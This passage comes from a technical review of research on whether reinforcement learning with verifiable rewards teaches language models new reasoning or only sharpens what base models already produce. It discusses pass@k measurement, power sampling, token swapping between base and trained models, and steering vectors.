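In a real test nobody knows p. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy result, because one lucky attempt decides whether the problem counts. In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues proposed a better method for models that write code. It uses a larger number of attempts, n, of which c are correct:

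pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong attempts. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 3, 56 of the 120 choices are all wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 53.3%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula gives 48.8%, and this method underestimates the true value on average.

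### Where the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k for a range of models before and after reward training.

| Subject | Models before reward training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
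| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics models were true base models, while the others had already received some fine-tuning. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and gave no worked examples in the prompt. They used up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on the AMC and AIME.

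The trained models did better with one attempt. But the untrained models improved faster with more attempts and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts in all three subjects. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Liu and colleagues had trained with their corrected version of GRPO also lost its early lead on the AIME.

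On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

They then measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the base model's own more typical responses. The test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

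Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model's existing solutions more frequent but adds no fundamentally new ones. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was fine-tuned on the stronger model's reasoning chains, solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

Their controlled experiments show that training length matters a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

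| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on the new Omni-MATH problems, while pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The researchers also compared six training algorithms. Three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500. The claim in the paper's summary that base models do better when k is large is therefore too broad for its data. The models also had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's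 671 billion.

### Right answers from faulty chains

A model with enough attempts will sometimes guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns of the same problem on any task with few possible answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct, a measure it calls CoT-Pass@K. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand.

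Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with a variant of GRPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which were newer than the base model. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and the AMC, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers, were too unlike Minerva's.

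Lucky guesses explain only part of the base models' success, however. Yue and colleagues had already checked chains of thought by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one valid chain, as did 5 of 6 on the AIME. A program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, yet base models overtook trained models in programming too when given enough attempts. The automatic judge may also have understated the base model's success, since it had to reject incomplete chains as well as wrong ones.

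Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct chains more common if they reach the right answer more often than faulty ones. The argument is the same as for checking, which becomes more common if it raises the chance of success. Faulty chains can persist for a long time, though. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

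### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues' results may depend on the kind of training they studied. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even under extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. The team also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

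This result differs from the table above, where coverage fell as training went on, possibly because more steps on a wide range of problems have a different effect from more repetitions of a few. With 128 problems per step, Yue and colleagues' model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times by step 450.

The checkpoint where reward training starts may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reward training that began directly from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, though 32 attempts are too few to rule out the original checkpoint overtaking the trained model with more attempts. The paper suggests that sharpening happens when a model has already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models showed sharpening without such fine-tuning.

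The clearest evidence that training can add answers comes from an artificial task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a piece of text, with meaningless names so that a model couldn't guess from their names what they did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts marks around each letter. Applying func_16 to "aab" gives "ab", and applying func_15 to the result gives "«a»«b»".

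The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function separately. They then trained it with GRPO on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final text. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the GRPO training.

The training used problems with at most two functions, but it raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reward training on single functions left accuracy on these longer problems near zero. After fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-function problems, accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

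On the easy problems, with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, just as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, the lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. If training only sharpened the model, this lead should have shrunk too, because extra attempts should let the starting model catch up. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies mostly used problems the base model could already solve, where training was unlikely to teach anything new.

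Training also changed the model's mistakes. Before training, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring that the functions were combined. Afterwards this mistake disappeared, and most failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

The skill also carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles before reward training on the text functions and 35% after it. The training did not help a model that hadn't learned the basics.

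Other experiments suggest that models learn to combine skills only if the training problems require it. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned pairs of mathematical skills separately failed in almost all cases on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks.

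*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. Reward training on chains of three to five sub-problems brought no improvement unless earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples, even though the model could solve each part alone. The length of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some two-function problems, so GRPO had correct responses to reinforce. A model that has never linked two parts may fail every attempt at a longer problem, leaving GRPO no correct responses to reinforce.

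### How training loses rare solutions

Even if training can add solutions, it can also remove some. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of its attempts. Training on easier problems produces plenty of correct responses, and the base model has hardly any success to lose on harder ones.

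If the base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, as in the invented test, all eight responses in a GRPO group will be wrong 85% of the time (0.98^8). Their rewards are then equal, so the group provides no training signal for that problem. Training on other problems still changes the same network and makes its output less varied. If this makes the rare solution much less likely before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it, the model effectively loses it.

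To protect these problems, Zhou's method first draws eight responses to each training problem from the unchanged base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, training only penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities on that problem. On Omni-MATH, averaged over three training runs, the method raised pass@1 from 25.1% with plain GRPO to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%.

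These numbers may be unreliable. The paper counts an average of 654 lost problems in the vulnerable range but only 201 among all problems, although the second count should include the first. Its scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, even though Zhou reports 1,000 training steps and Yue and colleagues' figures come from step 150. Other evidence supports the argument better.

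Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, examine how training can miss a rare method even on a problem the model often solves. Suppose 25% of attempts succeed, and 2% of attempts succeed by one unusual method. GRPO learns from a group of N responses only if it contains both right and wrong answers. The chance that it does, but that none of the responses uses the unusual method, is

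0.98^N − 0.23^N − 0.75^N

The chance that a group of attempts reinforces only the usual methods is about 35% for groups of two, 75% for groups of eight (a common size) and 52% for groups of 32. It is lower for very small groups because they often provide no training signal, and lower for large groups because they are more likely to include the unusual method.

Their remedy gives less weight to problems the model already solves most of the time. In its simplest form, it multiplies each advantage by the share of wrong responses in the group, so a group with seven of eight correct gets one eighth of its usual weight. With groups of eight, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics tests from 64.1% to 70.3% without lowering pass@1.

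Training repeatedly on the same problems makes this concentration worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% of the training weight to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

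In the same experiments, the model began to solve some problems early in training that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. When Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their setup gives a wrong response a reward of −1 instead of 0, so the model can presumably learn to avoid approaches that fail even when it has seen none that work.

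Zhou keeps the model close to its starting point on those hard problems, while Suqin Yuan and colleagues train only on them. Both report a higher pass@256, so it remains unclear how training should treat hard problems.

Training can also reward several answers at once. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three candidate answers in one response and rewarded it for each correct one. On a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three samples from an ordinarily trained model. However, its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinarily trained model.

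### What a thousand attempts can tell

No finite number of failures proves that a solution is absent from a model's output distribution. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time. From 1,024 failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%.

A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle any text will appear eventually. Yue and colleagues note that even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. In practice, sampling settings can rule some texts out. Yue and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability, so a solution that needed a less likely token could never appear.

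A claim that training added a solution therefore makes sense only when the number of attempts and the settings are stated. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, Lifan Yuan and colleagues' trained model solves many five-function problems that the starting model does not. This result can't show that the starting model would never solve them.

The opposite claim, that a base model already "has" a solution, may also mean little in practice. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.1% of the new Omni-MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, but a single attempt was right only 10.2% of the time. A correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one it is.

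Majority voting won't find an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, unless the wrong answers hardly ever agree. A scoring program needs to be extremely accurate to find it, because one that wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers will pass about ten of them along with the correct one. For someone without a better way to check, training that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50% makes the problem solvable, whether or not the solution counts as new.

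When a reliable check exists, such as a complete set of tests for a program or a proof checker, rare solutions are usable, and the obstacle is the number of tokens needed to find them. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts takes about five million tokens to find.

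## Power sampling and token swapping: what reward training changes

If reward training only sharpens a base model, a sampling method that favours the base model's likelier responses should raise accuracy about as much as training does. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested such a method, called power sampling. They raised the probability of every complete response to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Power sampling draws responses from this new distribution, called the power distribution. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely, without any change to the model's weights.

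### Whole responses and single tokens

Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but separately for each token, and the results can be very different. Suppose a model writes just two tokens, each either a or b. It writes ab 40% of the time, ba and bb 30% each, and never aa.

| Text | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 16% | 61% |
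| ba | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| bb | 30% | 42% | 19% |

Low-temperature sampling weights the first token *a* by 0.4⁴ and *b* by 0.6⁴, so the model starts with *a* only 16% of the time. These weights don't account for *b*'s 60% being split evenly between two continuations. Power sampling weights complete texts instead. The one text that starts with *a* gets 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and the two that start with *b* get 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 together, so the model starts with *a* 61% of the time.

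*Scalable Power Sampling* by Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) gives an example of why power sampling might help with reasoning. A model asked to add 2 and 2 begins with a plan 40% of the time and with a guess 60% of the time. Plans lead to the right answer in 95% of cases and guesses in 55%, so the model is right 71% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the model guess more often, and accuracy rises only to 74%. Power sampling raises it to 86%, because planning and then answering 4 is the single most likely response.

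But power sampling doesn't use any information about which answer is correct. If ab is the correct text in the first example, accuracy rises from 40% to 61%. If ba and bb are instead two ways of reaching the correct answer, accuracy falls from 60% to 39%. Majority voting would choose correctly in the second case because it adds up all the chains that lead to the same answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) describe a related problem in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Power sampling can make correct chains more likely and still worsen a later vote, because it concentrates on a narrow set of chains.

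The difference from reward training can be stated exactly. When training maximizes a reward r and penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, the best possible result is

p_trained(response) ∝ p_base(response) · exp(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, every correct response gains the same factor over every wrong one. The correct responses keep their probabilities relative to one another. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that the same formula gives the power distribution if the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the response's own probability. Power sampling therefore tests how well the base model's confidence can replace a check of the answer.

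### Rewriting a response many times

Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from 1953 that only needs to compare two responses at a time. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
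3. The program calculates R = [p(new)⁴ / p(old)⁴] × [q(old) / q(new)], where p is the base model's probability and q is the probability that the rewriting step produces that version. It accepts the new version with probability R, or always if R is 1 or more.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model writes the next block.

The second factor in R corrects for low-temperature rewriting already proposing some versions more often than others. In the two-token example, suppose the current text is ba and the rewriting step proposes ab. The first factor is (0.4/0.3)⁴ = 3.16, and the second is 41.8%/16.5% = 2.53. Their product, R, is 8, so the program always accepts the change. If the current text is ab and the step proposes ba, R is 1/8, so the program usually keeps ab. After many steps, the text is ab 61% of the time.

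Rewriting greatly increases the number of tokens generated. Each attempt replaces half of the text so far on average, so a response of T tokens takes about 10 × T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The average response in Karan and Du's experiment was 679 tokens long, which gives a factor of 8.84. The factor grows in proportion to length, so a response ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens with the same settings.

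### Close to reward training on short solutions

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO training on problems from the MATH training set. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one response per question:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, temperature 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
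| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward-trained model | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Training raised the MATH-500 score by 28.9 points, while power sampling raised it by 25.2 and low temperature alone by 19.4. Most of the apparent effect of training on this test therefore came from avoiding unlikely tokens. On programming, which the training had not covered, power sampling did better than the trained model. Its largest lead, almost 60 points on HumanEval, was with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. GRPO training on mathematics had lowered that model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so this lead is weak evidence about how power sampling compares with successful training.

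The trained Qwen model's responses averaged 671 tokens, only slightly more than the base model's 600, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write thousands of tokens. The experiment is good evidence that sharpening can explain most of the gain when training makes short solutions more reliable. It doesn't test whether sharpening can produce long chains with checks and second attempts.

Several samplers from 2026 reach similar accuracy on MATH-500 with the same model in much less time:

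- Ji and colleagues multiply each token's low-temperature probability by a factor estimated from trial continuations. They reached 75.8%, at 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5.
- Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, run many candidates in parallel and regularly replace weak ones with copies of strong ones. They reached 76.1% in 1.46 times the normal running time, compared with 18.2 times for Metropolis–Hastings.
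- Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite text only near tokens where the model was uncertain. They also reached 75.8%, and the method ran up to 12.6 times faster.

Plain majority voting among 16 responses did better than any of these. In Ji and colleagues' comparison it scored 78.9%, slightly above the trained model.

Talwar and colleagues doubt that these gains come from the power distribution. When they ran the Power-SMC sampler with 64 candidates, the final candidates had only six different beginnings among them, far too few to represent a distribution. They then tried a cruder method that keeps the four most likely of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH-500, almost the same as Power-SMC's 70.6%, so searching for likely text seems to be enough to produce the gains.

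They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. This raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 73.1% to 78.4%, more than any sampler did, but on Phi-3.5-mini the training did worse than Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, and the power distribution magnifies the drop by raising that probability to the fourth power. If each token has a probability of 90%, adding 100 tokens divides the response's probability by about 38,000, and its fourth power by about 2 × 10¹⁸. There are far more possible long responses than short ones, which offsets this drop in the base model, but much less so in the power distribution. Reward training usually makes chains longer, so its effect can't simply be to move a base model towards the power distribution.

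### The same method on AIME problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with a model that had learned to write long chains. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems without any prior fine-tuning. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The average response doubled from 3,248 tokens to 6,504, and the average number of times "Wait" appeared in a response rose from 0.3 to 5.7. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens.

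Power sampling did no better than greedy decoding. Over all 120 problems, it was right 10.9% of the time, compared with 11.7% for greedy decoding. It also made some of the long responses worse. The share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is very predictable, so a method that favours likely text may well produce more of it.

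On MATH-500, power sampling raised the same model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. The gain from power sampling is much smaller than Karan and Du's, partly because Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already gave their baseline much of the improvement that comes from avoiding unlikely tokens. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and it missed ten that ordinary sampling solved.

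This counts against the idea that reward training only favours what the base model already finds likely. However, the evidence covers only one power, 4, and one number of rewriting steps. The sampler also probably gets further from its target distribution as responses get longer. Even a perfect sampler might not do better, given the short responses that Talwar and colleagues found.

### Swapping four tokens in a hundred

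Zhang and colleagues' main experiment uses the two models to generate a single response. At each step, a program gives both models the same text and compares their most probable next tokens. If these match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's most probable token.

The first choices differed at only about 4% of positions, yet this token swapping reached 18.4% on the AIME problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered the full gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

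The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but the combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so this came to about 250 tokens in each. Every swapped token also became part of the text that the base model continued, so the trained model kept redirecting the response. The base model wrote the other 96%, which was nearly twice as many tokens as it would have written alone.

To find out which swaps matter, the researchers tested simpler changes to the base model:

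| Method on the 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, base model's own first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Token swapping | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and all 1,920 combined responses began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with this one word recovered 35% of the gain from training. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" helped less.

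A single word can do this because it signals what kind of text follows. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that opening with "Okay" raised the MATH-500 accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78%. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the text from a late stage of the model's training, "Chicken" became an effective opening too. The effect evidently comes from the worked solutions that followed the word in training, whose style the model continues, and not from the word itself. To this extent, reward training does select something the base model already has.

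With the same opening, "Alright", later swaps added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Part of this might come from picking the most likely token instead of sampling at uncertain points, but the fourth row of the table shows that this accounts for only 1.5 points. The rest depends on the trained model's most likely token differing from the base model's.

### "Wait" in the wrong place

Some of the later swaps look like the checking habits that reward training strengthens. In one successful response, the text had reached a total of 809 when the trained model's "Wait" led to the sentence "but we need to ensure that we are not double-counting". But such swaps were rare. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 swaps from 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and only 2.1% were openings or pause words such as "Wait". Three quarters changed ordinary wording,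 and another 12% changed the formatting of formulas.

Inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses by rule lowered accuracy. One rule inserted the word whenever the base model wrote a section heading straight after a formula, a place where the base and trained models often differ, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word almost that often on average. When the insertions were combined with the "Alright" opening, accuracy fell to 0.3%.

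When Qian and colleagues prevented reasoning models from writing such words, accuracy also fell. Both results would make sense if a pause helps only where there is something to check. A fixed rule also interrupts steps that were going well. These results apply to crude rules in an untrained base model, and don't show what happens when someone extends the chain of a model that has learned to use the extra text.

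Nobody has removed the 9,099 swaps one at a time, so it is unclear which of the ordinary wording changes matter. A paraphrase can make a useful next step more likely even if a human reader sees no difference, but many of the swaps may have had no effect.

### Keeping the base model's variety

Token swapping solved more problems in 16 attempts than the trained model did, and its lead grew with more attempts:

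| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Token swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models. The combination was 6.1 points ahead of the trained model, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the confidence interval for that lead includes zero. The pattern was the same with Qwen3-8B, where the base model scored 68.3%, the trained model 66.8% and the combination 72.5%.

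Using both models for different attempts doesn't give this result. In a simulated mixture, 92% of attempts came entirely from the trained model and the rest from the base model. This mixture matched token swapping on single attempts but solved only 61.5% of the problems with 256 attempts at each.

Reward training therefore seems to have two separable effects. It changes some first choices, which produces most of the accuracy, and it makes responses more alike, which reduces coverage. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. The combination keeps much of both the accuracy and the variety, which it could not do if the accuracy came from the loss of variety. This evidence suggests that sharpening in the narrow sense is partly a side effect of training.

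Lucky guesses may account for some of the difference at 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues checked only final answers, and a method with more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly. The result also doesn't prove that training created new solutions, because combining the two models produces responses that neither would write alone.

The largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters. The trained model's average of 6,504 tokens was also close to the limit of 8,192, so some chains probably stopped before reaching an answer. Token swapping is a research tool with little practical use because it runs both models at every step. The measurement with 256 attempts took about 1,012 hours of graphics processor time.

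### How small the changes are

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured how reward training changes next-token probabilities in the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. They had the trained model write responses, then calculated the next-token probabilities that it and the original model gave at every position. They compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. They treated values above 0.1 as large. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 70% and 30% to 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 0.08, so a large value usually means a clear change of preference.

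The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained without a penalty for leaving the base model, and at more than 98% in a version trained with the more restrictive SimpleRL recipe. The differences were largest near the start of responses, which fits the effect of "Alright". Fine-tuning the same base model on written solutions changed far more positions. This makes sense because fine-tuning pushes a model towards somebody else's wording, while reward training only reinforces text that the model wrote itself.

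Meng and colleagues also swapped tokens, in both directions:

| Training and direction of swapping, AIME 2024 | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, trained model's tokens into base model's text | 38 | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL, base model's tokens into trained model's text | 29 | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, trained model's tokens into base model's text | 280 | 8.2% → over 44% |
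| DAPO, base model's tokens into trained model's text | 173 | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model also depends on these choices. The reverse swaps show that it does, since letting the base model make a few dozen of them removed the whole gain. In both directions, accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive.

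At the positions with large divergence, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, only about 5% of these first choices had a probability below 1% in the base model. Meng and colleagues conclude that training mostly reorders plausible tokens and rarely introduces new ones, though they add that the rare cases may still be important.

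This is sharpening at the level of single tokens, but the base model may still rarely write the whole chain. If a chain needs 38 particular choices and the base model makes each with a probability of 50%, it will make all of them about once in 275 billion attempts. The odds are better on real problems, because many different chains lead to the answer, and the base model does solve some problems alone. But a long series of individually plausible choices can still be practically out of reach.

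### Tokens where the model is undecided

Many of the changes fall on tokens where the base model was uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it gives them 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Most tokens in a chain have low entropy, because they complete a word or copy a number. The few with high entropy tend to occur where the text could go in different directions, such as at the start of a new step.

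*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that models given reward training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy reasoned as well as those trained on all tokens, and sometimes better. Training on only the other 80% contributed little. Meng and colleagues found a less clear pattern. SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain tokens, but DAPO also changed many that the base model had been confident about.

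Zhang and colleagues could locate most of the changes from the base model's uncertainty alone. They trained a small classifier, without access to the trained model, to find the 10% of positions where the two models' probabilities differed most. When given one of these positions and one other, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. But when they applied power sampling only at the positions it picked, pass@1 on the AIME problems was 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling. The base model's probabilities make it easy to see where it is undecided, but not which option is better.

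A less intensive form of training may be enough to supply that information. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduces a method that fine-tunes a base model only at high-entropy decision points in its own responses. Models trained this way matched or exceeded reward-trained models on mathematics tests with a small fraction of the computation and data. The paper presents this as evidence that reward training selects among existing options and adds no new abilities. The method still has to change the model's weights, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that better sampling could replace training.

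### Learning when to use a skill

Token swapping gives the base model the trained model's exact wording. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave the base model less help. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's chains into 5 to 15 groups according to the network's internal states. The groups correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each group, they then found a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal state.

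During generation, whenever the two models would pick different tokens, the program uses the trained model's internal state to identify the kind of step and adds the matching vector to the base model. The base model still generates the text. If it then performs nearly as well as the trained model, it must already have been able to carry out the steps but not to select when to use them.

For four models trained only with rewards, steering the base model recovered an average of 76% of the gain from reward training and affected about 5% to 12% of tokens. With Qwen2.5-32B, steering raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery to 20–28% in the two models tested, and using random vectors made the base model worse. Both the timing and the content of the steering therefore matter, as the failure of the fixed "Wait"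 rules suggests.

Steering recovered a below-average share of the gain on harder problems. For the two larger models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, it recovered about 90% of the gain on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of MATH problems. The rest of the gain may come from something new that the models learned, or the few vectors may be too coarse to represent it. All responses were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for long chains of reasoning.

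Steering recovered only 11% of the gain for four models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains. Venhoff and colleagues infer that this fine-tuning teaches new kinds of steps, while reward training teaches when to use old ones. Yue and colleagues' results for a distilled model are consistent with this. But steering recovered only about 20% of the gain for QwQ-32B, which had fine-tuning followed by reward training. DeepSeek-R1 and many other reasoning models have had both kinds of training, so conclusions from models trained only with rewards may not apply to them.

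The vectors also don't come purely from the base model. The researchers adjusted them until the base model predicted the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what training added. Like token swapping, the method also uses the trained model at every step. It can locate the decisions that training improved, but it needs an already trained model to determine what those decisions should be.

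## Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different token budgets: how much length contributes

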